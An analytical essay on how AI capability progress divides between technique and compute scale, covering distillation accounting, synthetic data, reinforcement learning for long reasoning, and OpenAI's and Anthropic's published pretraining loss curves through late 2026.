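Suppose a teacher model has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens, which took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its developer then trains a 10-billion-parameter student on the teacher's predictions for 2 trillion tokens of text. Training the student takes 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, and running the teacher over the text takes another 4 × 10²³. Suppose also that ordinary training would need 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to produce an equally good model.

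| Compute included | Total (FLOP) | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 1.2 × 10²³ | 10× |
| Also running the teacher | 5.2 × 10²³ | 2.3× |
| Also training the teacher | 6.5 × 10²⁴ | 0.18× |

In total, distillation took more than five times as much compute as ordinary training. It would still make sense if the developer wanted the teacher model anyway or could spread the teacher's compute over several students. Training ten such students on the same predictions would raise the overall gain to a factor of about 1.6.

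Most efficiency estimates use the first row. Epoch AI leaves out the compute used for synthetic data generation and similar work when it estimates a model's training compute. If an ordinary model had reached the student's level a year earlier with 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a researcher would record a tenfold improvement in a year, even if ordinary training had not improved. The effect can also recur, because each new generation of large models makes a better teacher, so a student of fixed size keeps improving. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* proposes this as the main reason that the cost of running a model of given quality has fallen about threefold a year.

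Distillation helps developers who are behind more than those at the frontier, because the developer of the best model has no stronger teacher. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) also finds that, for any given teacher, ordinary training produces a better student once the student has enough compute or text, as it eventually would with a frontier-sized budget.

There are exceptions. In the 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, a model trained to imitate a group of eight did better than any single model they could train directly on the same text. Even a model trained to imitate another of the same size improved. A leading company could use these methods when it runs short of text. It could also have a model reason at length about a problem and train the next model to reach the answer more quickly. Epoch AI thinks there is some chance that OpenAI's o3 learned partly from GPT-4.5, a larger model.

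### Whether data can keep improving

The case for a slowdown is that a developer can replace bad text with good only once. The collections in *pretraining progress is mostly data* were mostly different selections from the same Common Crawl, and the researchers describe this kind of selection as using up a finite stock. If Mohri and colleagues are right, selection will also help less as training runs grow. Millidge expects the easy gains from data to slow, and expects architecture and optimizers to contribute more. Developers can keep paying experts to write examples of every skill, but Millidge expects this to be slow and extremely expensive.

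Others expect models to keep supplying better text. One risk is model collapse, in which models trained on other models' writing get steadily worse. Kang and colleagues saw no sign of it with rephrased text, and they estimate that most mixtures containing synthetic text have a lower irreducible loss than web text alone. But they did see some of the predicted damage with textbook-style text, and they tested only one round of training, whereas collapse should build up over many. AI companies are spending billions of dollars on data, including environments for reinforcement learning, so they evidently still expect it to pay off.

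The evidence that stronger models write better training text is weak so far. Kang and colleagues found that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters produced better rephrasings than one with 3 billion, but a 70-billion-parameter version did no better and sometimes did worse. *BeyondWeb* reports only marginal gains above 3 billion parameters. The recent improvements in rephrasing seem to come from better choices of what to rewrite and how, which researchers can keep refining by experiment. AI systems that automate research might do this much faster. But rewriting a web page is easy, and neither study tested writing correct solutions to hard problems, where a model's strength should matter much more because it has to be able to solve the problem.

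## Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The biggest change in technique since 2024 has been reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason at length before it answers. This training also relies on hard problems with checkable solutions. OpenAI released the first models of this kind, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. The method raised scores a great deal with very little extra training compute. But it also made each answer take far more compute, and developers then used many times more compute for the reinforcement learning, so part of the advance came from scale.

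### Training a model to reason

A developer starts with a pretrained model and a large set of problems that software can check, such as mathematics questions with known answers or programming tasks with tests. A common version of the method repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several attempts at a problem, including its reasoning.
2. A program checks the results and gives each attempt a score of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
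3. The training software compares each score with the average for that problem.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

Suppose the model gets 2 of 8 attempts at a problem right. The average score is 0.25, so each right attempt counts for +0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25. If the model gets all 8 right or all 8 wrong, every difference is zero and it learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need a steady supply of problems near the limit of what the model can do.

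Training makes long attempts more common, even though the score does not reward length. Attempts succeed more often when the model breaks the problem into parts, checks its work and corrects its mistakes, and such attempts are long.

Longer reasoning helps because a model does a fixed amount of arithmetic per token, about two operations per parameter. It can't fit a long calculation into one token, but it can write down an intermediate result and use it in the next step. An answer of 10,000 tokens takes about 20 times as much compute to generate as an answer of 500.

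Redwood Research attributes most capability gains since GPT-4 to written-out reasoning. Its paper *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates the length of task, in human working time, that models can complete without writing out any reasoning. That length has taken about twice as long to double as the length of software tasks that models complete with reasoning allowed, which doubled every 182 days. The two trends also cover different kinds of task, so the gap between them may not be due to reasoning alone.

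### What the switch was worth

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. According to oaoage, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but their scores rose less, from 130 to 133 to 140.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits reinforcement learning with much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 on Epoch AI's index. Longer reasoning and a stronger starting model probably contributed too. The index measures o3 with its long reasoning included, and OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length but scored about 8 points higher than GPT-4o.

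In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg converted such gaps into compute-equivalent gains in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models. They used it to estimate how much compute a non-reasoning model would have needed to match o1, then divided that by GPT-4o's compute. On GPQA Diamond, the test of advanced science questions, the gain was about 9. Across other model pairs and two mathematics tests, it was also around 10, ranging from roughly 1 to 100. The reasoning models had probably taken less than 20% more training compute.

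Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without long reasoning, which let Ho and Berg separate the effect of the training from that of reasoning for longer. The two contributed about equally, so in a tenfold gain, each would account for a factor of about 3.2. The training's share may be smaller, because even with long reasoning switched off, Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5. Switching it on multiplied the number by another 10 to 20.

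The tenfold figure may also be too low because pretraining techniques improved along the curve, as in Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b. It is also based on few models, some of which may have been trained on the test questions. Ho and Berg thought the gain was plausibly larger than the Transformer's, but Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues later estimated the Transformer's advantage at well above tenfold at large scale.

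Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined, and raised scores by more than 5 percentage points on most of the rest. It barely helped with writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken, and helped most in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. Benchmark designers also prefer questions with checkable answers, so an average over benchmarks probably overstates the gain in ordinary work.

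### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

Before GPT-5, each GPT model took more compute to train than the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less than GPT-4.5, released that February, but scored about 12 points higher on Epoch AI's index.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop in compute to the returns on post-training. Until late 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New post-training methods then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer who had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance with $20 million and $2 million, about one-ninth of the original total.

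OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because reinforcement learning takes many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and requires good problems that people have to design and collect. Under pressure from competitors, OpenAI did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model. Using a smaller model saved compute only in the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from an estimated $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so the company may well have used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5.

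The low starting point also made reinforcement learning cheap to scale, for a while. If pretraining takes 100 units of compute:

| Post-training compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% |

The first tenfold increase barely changes the total, so any improvement it brings looks like pure technique. The third increase would need a data centre several times larger. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months, which would take them from the first row to the third in eight months. OpenAI and Anthropic indicated in early 2025 that they could not keep up their rate of scaling for more than one or two years, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

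o3 is an early case of this kind of scaling. OpenAI staff, quoted in *o3 oh my*, described o1 as "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning and said that o3 came from scaling that training further. In OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini*, the company reported that large-scale reinforcement learning follows the same trend of more compute bringing better performance that it had seen in pretraining. OpenAI had raised both training compute in this stage and reasoning at the time of use by another factor of ten. On Epoch AI's index, the step from GPT-4o to o1 was worth about 13 points, and the step from o1 to o3 about 4. Adopting the method brought most of the improvement, and ten times the compute added a smaller amount.

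### The faster pace since 2024

Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterward. The length of software tasks that models can complete, as measured by METR, also began growing 40% faster in October 2024. The April date is five months before OpenAI released a reasoning model, but so few models set records that the estimated date could easily be off by that much. Scores from before 2023 are also very uncertain.

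*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) compared eight kinds of trend line by how well each predicted later results. On three of four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of earlier data. The three measures that sped up focus heavily on mathematics and programming.

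Progress both jumped and sped up, and the faster pace has lasted. By Epoch AI's scores, the frontier rose about 15 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 in September 2026 implies about 14 points a year since GPT-5. If adopting the method had only given models a one-time jump, progress should have returned to its old speed by now.

In November 2026, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the companies sped up at different times. The acceleration of 2024 was almost entirely OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed none then, but their pace of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so the frontier never reached four times its original speed. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later, caused both speed-ups.

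Epoch AI's scores fit the pattern. The score of Anthropic's best model rose by about 13 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and by about 22 a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But Anthropic had a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by February 2025, so nostalgebraist's explanation works only if the company adopted the method early and scaled it up much later. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR thinks AI's help with research explains most of the acceleration. dprkay (2026) suggests in *dprkay's Shortform* that a larger class of model caused a jump, which was followed by a milder speed-up. Published scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

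If nostalgebraist is right, a company can double its pace this way only once, but that doesn't imply that the current pace will fall.

### The ceiling on a single training run

Pretraining loss keeps falling slowly as compute grows. Scores in reinforcement learning follow a different curve, as Khatri and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They ran experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour) and modelled the share of problems a model solves as

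R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the score at the start and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Progress is slow at first, then fast, then slow again near the ceiling.

A change in technique can therefore raise the ceiling or bring the model to the same ceiling sooner. Three invented recipes, all starting at 20% with B = 1, illustrate the difference. The basic recipe has a ceiling of 60% and gets halfway there after 10,000 GPU-hours. The faster one has the same ceiling but gets halfway after 5,000. The third has a ceiling of 70% but needs 20,000 GPU-hours to get halfway.

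| GPU-hours | Basic | Faster | Higher ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24% | 27% | 22% |
| 10,000 | 40% | 47% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 56% | 58% | 62% |
| 1,000,000 | 60% | 60% | 69% |

The faster recipe has a compute-equivalent gain of 2 at every scale. The higher-ceiling recipe's gain starts below 1 and grows without limit, because the basic recipe could not reach 62% with any amount of compute. A researcher who compared the recipes only at 1,000 GPU-hours would choose the wrong one.

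Khatri and colleagues found that many of the details researchers argue about mainly affect how quickly the model improves. These include how the scores are averaged and rescaled, the order in which problems are presented, and how the model keeps writing new attempts while training on old ones. The ceiling on the model's performance depended more on its size, the length of the answers it could write, the number of attempts in each update, the formula that turns scores into updates, and the numerical precision of the final layer. Longer answers slowed early progress but raised the final score. Some of these factors, such as model size, are matters of scale, while others are refinements of technique.

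Model size mattered most. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that a large mixture-of-experts model matched and then overtook a model with 8 billion parameters using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. This gives some support to Pachocki's view that later training mostly draws on what a model learned in pretraining. It also means a company can raise the limit on performance by starting again from a better pretrained model.

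The ceiling is weak evidence about whether the method as a whole is flattening. It applies to one model, one recipe and one kind of problem, and a score on a fixed set of problems can't exceed 100%. Developers can also move on to harder problems. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the plateau usually appears only late in training, which most runs with limited compute don't reach. Over the usual range, a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits about as well as a curve that levels off. In mathematics, both gave highly reliable forecasts up to twice the compute used to fit them, but in coding and planning the forecasts varied more.

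### Ord's case against reinforcement learning

The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning is a very inefficient way to turn compute into ability. In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token. In the basic form of reinforcement learning, it generates an entire answer and gets feedback only on whether the answer was right. That feedback provides at most one bit of information, and less when the result is predictable (about 0.47 bits if the model succeeds 10% of the time and 0.08 if it succeeds 1% of the time). An attempt of 10,000 tokens therefore provides at most a ten-thousandth of a bit per token, and this ratio falls as tasks get longer.

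Ord also compared OpenAI's graphs of scores against compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale. Scores rose about half as steeply with compute spent on reinforcement learning as with compute spent on each answer. Typically, 100 times as much compute per answer raises a model's score on a hard mathematics test from about 20% to 80%. At half the slope, the same improvement would take 100², or 10,000, times as much compute for reinforcement learning. The early gains were affordable because developers started with almost no reinforcement learning. Once reinforcement learning took as much compute as pretraining, Ord expected most further gains to come from longer answers, which cost more every time someone uses the model.

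The count of bits is right, but bits differ in value. Much of what a model learns from a page of text concerns wording, whereas a test result shows whether a whole line of reasoning worked. Ord's slope also depends on the particular training recipe. Experiments by Khatri and colleagues show that a better recipe or a larger model changes how much a given amount of reinforcement learning achieves. The extra computation for long answers need not be permanent, because developers can distil one model's long reasoning into shorter answers from the next.

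Results since then do not show the slowdown that Ord's argument suggests. A tenfold increase every four months from September 2024 would have multiplied post-training compute a million times by September 2026. If post-training began at 1% of pretraining compute, it would now take 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining did then, far more than anyone could have spent. Growth in reinforcement learning compute must therefore have slowed greatly, yet the frontier kept rising at 14 or 15 points a year.

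Better pretrained models could explain some of that. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to remove their effect, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. A regression predicted each model's index score from its release date and the loss of its pretrained base model. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0), which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year that the best open models gained overall.

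All 19 models already reasoned at length, so this improvement came after the switch. It reflects longer answers and distillation as well as better reinforcement learning, and a straight line fitted to 18 months of data can't show a gradual slowdown. Ivanov also cautions that the result may not hold for the leading closed models, whose developers have no stronger model to distill. But the result is good evidence that post-training was still improving models in mid-2026.

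### Dividing the gain between technique and scale

If scale means training compute alone, the gain from the switch to reasoning came almost entirely from technique. The gain was tenfold and took at most 20% more compute, so technique accounts for more than nine-tenths of it on a logarithmic scale.

Counting the compute used to run the model changes that. In the earlier example, a model with 100 billion parameters took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If reasoning lengthens its answers from 500 tokens to 10,000, the extra tokens use as much compute as training did after about 3 billion answers. Ho and Berg attribute half of the gain to longer answers, so counting all the compute would put technique's share closer to half.

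Even that half is partly a joint effect, because an older model told to write 20 times as much would not have used the extra tokens nearly as well. Longer answers explain less in mathematics and software engineering, where Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that holding running costs fixed made much less difference than in science. Cheaper computing helped there too, but models must also have become better at using each token.

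Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that reinforcement learning on checkable problems matters but can't sensibly be expressed as a saving in compute. That seems too strong for tasks that older models could do, since a small model with reasoning training can match a much larger one without it, but it is a good objection for the hardest tasks. Ho and Berg acknowledge that a very large gain may be measured against a hypothetical model, because there isn't enough text to pretrain one that size.

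The balance between technique and scale also shifted over time. The step from GPT-4o to o1 came mainly from a new method and longer answers. During 2025, developers multiplied the compute for reinforcement learning, so much of what looked like progress in technique came from scaling a training stage whose compute had been too small to notice. Post-training kept improving after that easy growth in compute ran out, at least among open models, which suggests that technique was again contributing more. How much of the recent progress in frontier models came from technique depends on how much pretraining improved over the same period.

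## Whether pretraining stalled between 2023 and 2026

While reasoning training raised scores in 2024 and 2025, many people in the field came to think that pretraining had stopped improving. In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start his own company, told Reuters that month that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. A year later he told Dwarkesh Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research, though with much bigger computers.

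Orion became GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as its largest model so far. It cost developers 30 times as much per input token as GPT-4o. Many users liked its writing, but it did worse in mathematics and programming than the smaller reasoning models. Within two months, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model from its service for developers. Many observers took this as confirmation of the reports.

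"Pretraining has plateaued" could mean several things. A large training run might miss the loss that the scaling law predicts. It might reach that loss but produce a model that is little more useful than smaller ones. Or a company might stop building larger models because it gets more from spending the money elsewhere. Outsiders couldn't tell which had happened, because companies kept their models' losses secret until November 2026.

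### What OpenAI's losses show

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published the pretraining losses of 13 OpenAI models, starting with GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested all the models on the same sample of its own source code, which it had kept out of training. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German news article, lists some of the losses and the abilities that Pachocki associates with them. The probabilities below are calculated from the losses. Each is the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gave to the correct next token.

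| Model | Loss | Typical probability | Abilities that appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models in late 2026 | below 0.8 | over 45% | Large gains in computer security and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematical problems |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference in loss between GPT-4, from March 2023, and GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The main exception in that period was the larger GPT-4.5. The loss then began to fall with GPT-5.3 and was far lower by GPT-6.2. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning.

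METR fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Cotra and Denain report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, roughly seven times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and METR gives a range of 4 to 10 times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article.

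Even the slow rate depends heavily on the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The loss fell by 0.08 in that step, more than the roughly 0.07 that a rate of 0.022 a year implies for the whole period from late 2022 to February 2026. From GPT-4 to o3, two years later, it fell by less than 0.01. A trend line that starts at GPT-4 will therefore be almost flat and show a sharper break.

However, the flat stretch doesn't represent a long series of failed attempts, since GPT-4o, o1 and o3 may come from only one or two pretraining runs. The chart counts them as separate models, but their losses are almost the same, as one would expect if OpenAI had trained them from the same pretrained model or close relatives of it.

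GPT-4.5 is the best test of whether a bigger run disappointed. Its loss of 0.876 is 0.034 below GPT-4's. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and one of the lower estimates for GPT-4.5 is ten times that. Ten times the compute should have brought the loss down to about 0.81, assuming no irreducible loss and an exponent of 0.05, or to about 0.83, assuming an irreducible loss of 0.5 and an exponent of 0.1. By either calculation, GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 only as much as two to two and a half times the compute should have allowed, and any better techniques OpenAI had found in two years should have lowered the loss further.

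That supports the reports of a disappointing run, but the exponents come mostly from experiments on ordinary text rather than on OpenAI's code. A change in tokenizer may also make the comparison unfair to GPT-4.5.

### Anthropic's losses kept falling

Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December. It runs from Claude 1, released in 2023, to three internal models from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心, the November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and, on Anthropic's measure of capability, scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best released model.

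METR compared the two curves in an update to its analysis. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat.

The difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves is the best evidence against a limit on pretraining itself, since such a limit should have held back both companies at about the same time. Anthropic's progress was uneven too. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses, but they came out within nine months of one another, while OpenAI went almost three years with little improvement. This suggests that OpenAI had a problem, or other priorities, that Anthropic did not share to the same degree.

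*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of the curves can be compared, not their values, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Both use their own code, and some code is much easier to predict than other code. For example, any model would have a low loss on a collection full of repeated boilerplate.

The companies' tokenizers differ too. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If the first model's tokenizer divides the file into 1,000 tokens and the second's into 900, their losses per token are 0.90 and 1.00. A reader comparing losses per token would wrongly conclude that the first model was better.

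Even the slopes are only roughly comparable, because a fall of 0.1 in loss means more on text where the loss is already close to its irreducible level than on text where it is still far above it. A bend in a company's curve is easier to interpret, provided the company has kept the same test set and units.

### How much improvement the 2026 fall represents

The size of a fall from about 0.90 to 0.76 is hard to judge directly, but the scaling law can convert it into the effective compute that OpenAI would have needed to add. That estimate depends heavily on the irreducible loss, and Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows how low it is.

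| Assumed irreducible loss | Effective compute needed, exponent 0.05 | Effective compute needed, exponent 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29× | 5× |
| 0.3 | 200× | 14× |
| 0.5 | 5,500× | 74× |

The calculation assumes that one scaling law describes all of OpenAI's models on this text, so the figures are only a guide to size.

They can be compared with the gains OpenAI might have had in reserve. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.1 times a year, and the usual estimate is that pretraining techniques become 3 times as efficient each year. A company that missed two years of both could catch up by using about 17 times as much compute with techniques 9 times as efficient, which together are equivalent to about 150 times as much compute. That is enough for four of the six cases in the table. The other two assume both an irreducible loss and the lower exponent, which is less likely because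 researchers usually find higher exponents when they allow for an irreducible loss.

Two ordinary years of progress arriving all at once could probably have produced the fall of 2026, so it doesn't by itself show that pretraining research has sped up.

### Resumed scaling and saved-up research

On LessWrong, gw (2026) makes a similar argument from timing in *gw's Shortform*, describing it as common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. The bend in METR's plot falls close to a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time.

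According to gw, OpenAI first solved its pretraining problems, then applied its accumulated research, and then used computing power that had been growing in the meantime. gw guesses that the same pretrained model was behind both GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's solution in September of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. That would leave five or six months between Spud and its successor. The largest training runs take an estimated three or four months, so OpenAI had time to scale up again, perhaps in more than one overlapping step.

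Other reports fit this account. The Information wrote in December 2025 that OpenAI was developing a model code-named Garlic and believed it had fixed earlier problems with pretraining. OpenAI's very large data centre in Abilene, Texas, was due to reach full size in 2026, so the company would have had the hardware for a larger run at about the right time.

gw doesn't claim that the account is definitely true, but considers it the default explanation that any other has to beat, and criticizes METR for leaving it out. That seems a fair criticism. METR's headline figure compares OpenAI's recovery with its worst period. If we ignore the bend and measure from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by about 0.04 a year, less than twice the slow rate in METR's fit.

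Still, gw combines two causes. If OpenAI mainly used more compute, the fall was a return to scaling, and future progress will depend on how quickly OpenAI can build data centres. If it mainly applied two years of saved-up research, then people who said in 2025 that only small tweaks remained were wrong, or at least underestimated how much small tweaks add up to. Brockman's description favours research, but executives have reason to credit their researchers, and we can't infer from a statement about one model how much of the gain came from each cause.

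Anthropic's models offer some indirect evidence. Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. That is at most about half the lower estimate for GPT-4.5, yet those models were far more capable. Much of the gain comes from post-training, and Anthropic has not said how the compute for its internal models compares. Still, the released models show that a company could reach the 2026 frontier without an enormous training run.

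### Whether AI sped up the research

Another explanation is that AI systems had begun to speed up research, including research on pretraining. The main evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which Davidson (2026) summarizes in *Updates from METR report*. According to that summary, progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in speed while growth in training compute did not accelerate, and METR guesses that AI was mostly responsible. METR also thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but the public version of the assessment omits the details.

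If AI help with research were the main cause at OpenAI too, its loss should keep falling quickly, or even faster, because the models doing the research keep improving. Loss should also start falling faster at every other company that relies heavily on AI for research. Anthropic's loss does seem to have fallen faster in 2026, which is weak evidence for this explanation.

OpenAI's account fits less well with the idea that AI caused the fall in loss during 2026. Pachocki describes how, soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single internal discussion thread. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI thinks a similar series of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. If AI had already caused the 2026 fall in loss, it would be odd to describe those advances as still to come. AI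 could still have helped by writing code and running experiments, without producing fundamental advances.

The timing also fits this explanation poorly. Spud appeared around March 2026, so most of the research behind it took place in 2024 and 2025, when AI systems were much less useful to researchers. AI help is therefore a more plausible cause of the later part of the fall than of the bend.

### Whether the break is a measurement artifact

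Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely, and notes that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small.

A small sample makes each value less precise. But OpenAI tested every model on the same text, so an unusually hard or easy passage affects all of them, and much of the error cancels when we compare models. Chance alone is unlikely to produce such large gains from each new model to the next.

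The tokenizer is a more serious concern for the flat years. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published losses may not correct for this. If the newer tokenizer divides the code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would be equivalent to about 0.96 in the new units. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be a real improvement of more than 0.05 that the chart doesn't show. With the same correction, GPT-4.5's disappointing loss of 0.876 would be about 0.83 in GPT-4's units, close to what the scaling law predicted.

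The change can't explain the fall in 2026, though, because it happened two years earlier. A tokenizer could have produced that fall only if OpenAI had switched again, to one that divides the same code into about 18% more tokens. Companies generally try to use fewer tokens, since each one takes compute to process.

The choice of text may matter more. OpenAI's programming models became a major product, and a company that trains on a larger share of code will get a lower loss on code even if its model predicts other text no better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, cites the amount of code in the training mix as an example of the unglamorous work that still improves pretraining. oaoage reports Anthropic's warning that a company can change its loss by changing its training setup or the format of the test.

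The curve would then overstate the improvement in pretraining as a whole, though the fall would still mean something, because better prediction of code is a real gain for a company that sells programming tools. OpenAI could settle the question by measuring its existing models' loss on several kinds of text, per character instead of per token.

### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions about the loss a model reaches with a given amount of compute, and about what happens next:

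| Explanation | Loss at a fixed amount of compute | Loss over time after 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Resumed scaling | Little changed | Falls at the pace of compute growth once OpenAI has caught up |
| Saved-up research | Drops once | Returns to a slower rate once the backlog runs out |
| AI help with research | Keeps dropping, faster than before 2026 | Continues to fall steeply, at other companies too |
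| Measurement artifact | The break shrinks on other kinds of text | Depends on the test text and units |

The last column will provide a test fairly soon. Pachocki expects further major capabilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76 in late 2026, OpenAI would reach that range in about five or six months at METR's recent rate, or in around three or four years at the rate before 2026. A slowdown in 2027 after one or two more large models would favour a backlog as the explanation. A steady fall in the loss throughout 2027 would be harder to explain without faster research or much faster growth in compute.

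On present evidence, a mixture of resumed scaling and saved-up research is the most likely explanation for most of the fall. It accounts for the flat period as well as the break, fits what OpenAI staff have said, and can produce a fall of about the right size. AI help may have added to the fall. A measurement artifact could well have exaggerated the contrast between the two periods, but probably didn't create it.

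### Why capability scores did not break trend

If pretraining suddenly began improving several times faster, capability scores might be expected to jump too, but METR finds no break at the corresponding time in the Epoch Capabilities Index or in its own METR Capability Index, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) use in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

GPT-4.5 has a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scores 10 points higher on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. If every 0.028 drop in loss added 10 points, METR's recent rate of 0.156 a year would add about 55 points a year. The frontier actually rose by about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's version, about as fast as before. One pair of models is a poor basis for a conversion rate, especially since GPT-4.5's post-training also differed, but the gap is too wide for small errors to explain.

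Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggested a possible explanation in a research note on 5 December. As Techkoll reports it, models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how effectively they use many output tokens to solve a problem. Both capability indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so a model can score higher by reasoning better at length while its pretraining loss hardly changes. OpenAI's models have differed over time in the balance between these two abilities. METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

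The first half of the idea has good support. Scores rose quickly in 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI's loss was flat and reasoning training was new. Epoch AI points out that developers made several changes within the same few months, including more reinforcement learning, more compute for each answer and written-out reasoning. The programming test that showed no acceleration in Epoch AI's comparison also leaves models less room to benefit from working at length, though Epoch AI instead suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of task.

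The second half is harder to support. If pretraining improved much faster in 2026 while the total rose steadily, gains from the use of output tokens must have slowed at about the same time. That would be a coincidence unless the two are connected, which they could be because a company has limited computing power and staff. OpenAI put its effort into post-training when that offered the better return, and it may have moved some of that effort back to pretraining once the easy gains ran out. The pace of overall progress would then change less than the pace of either part.

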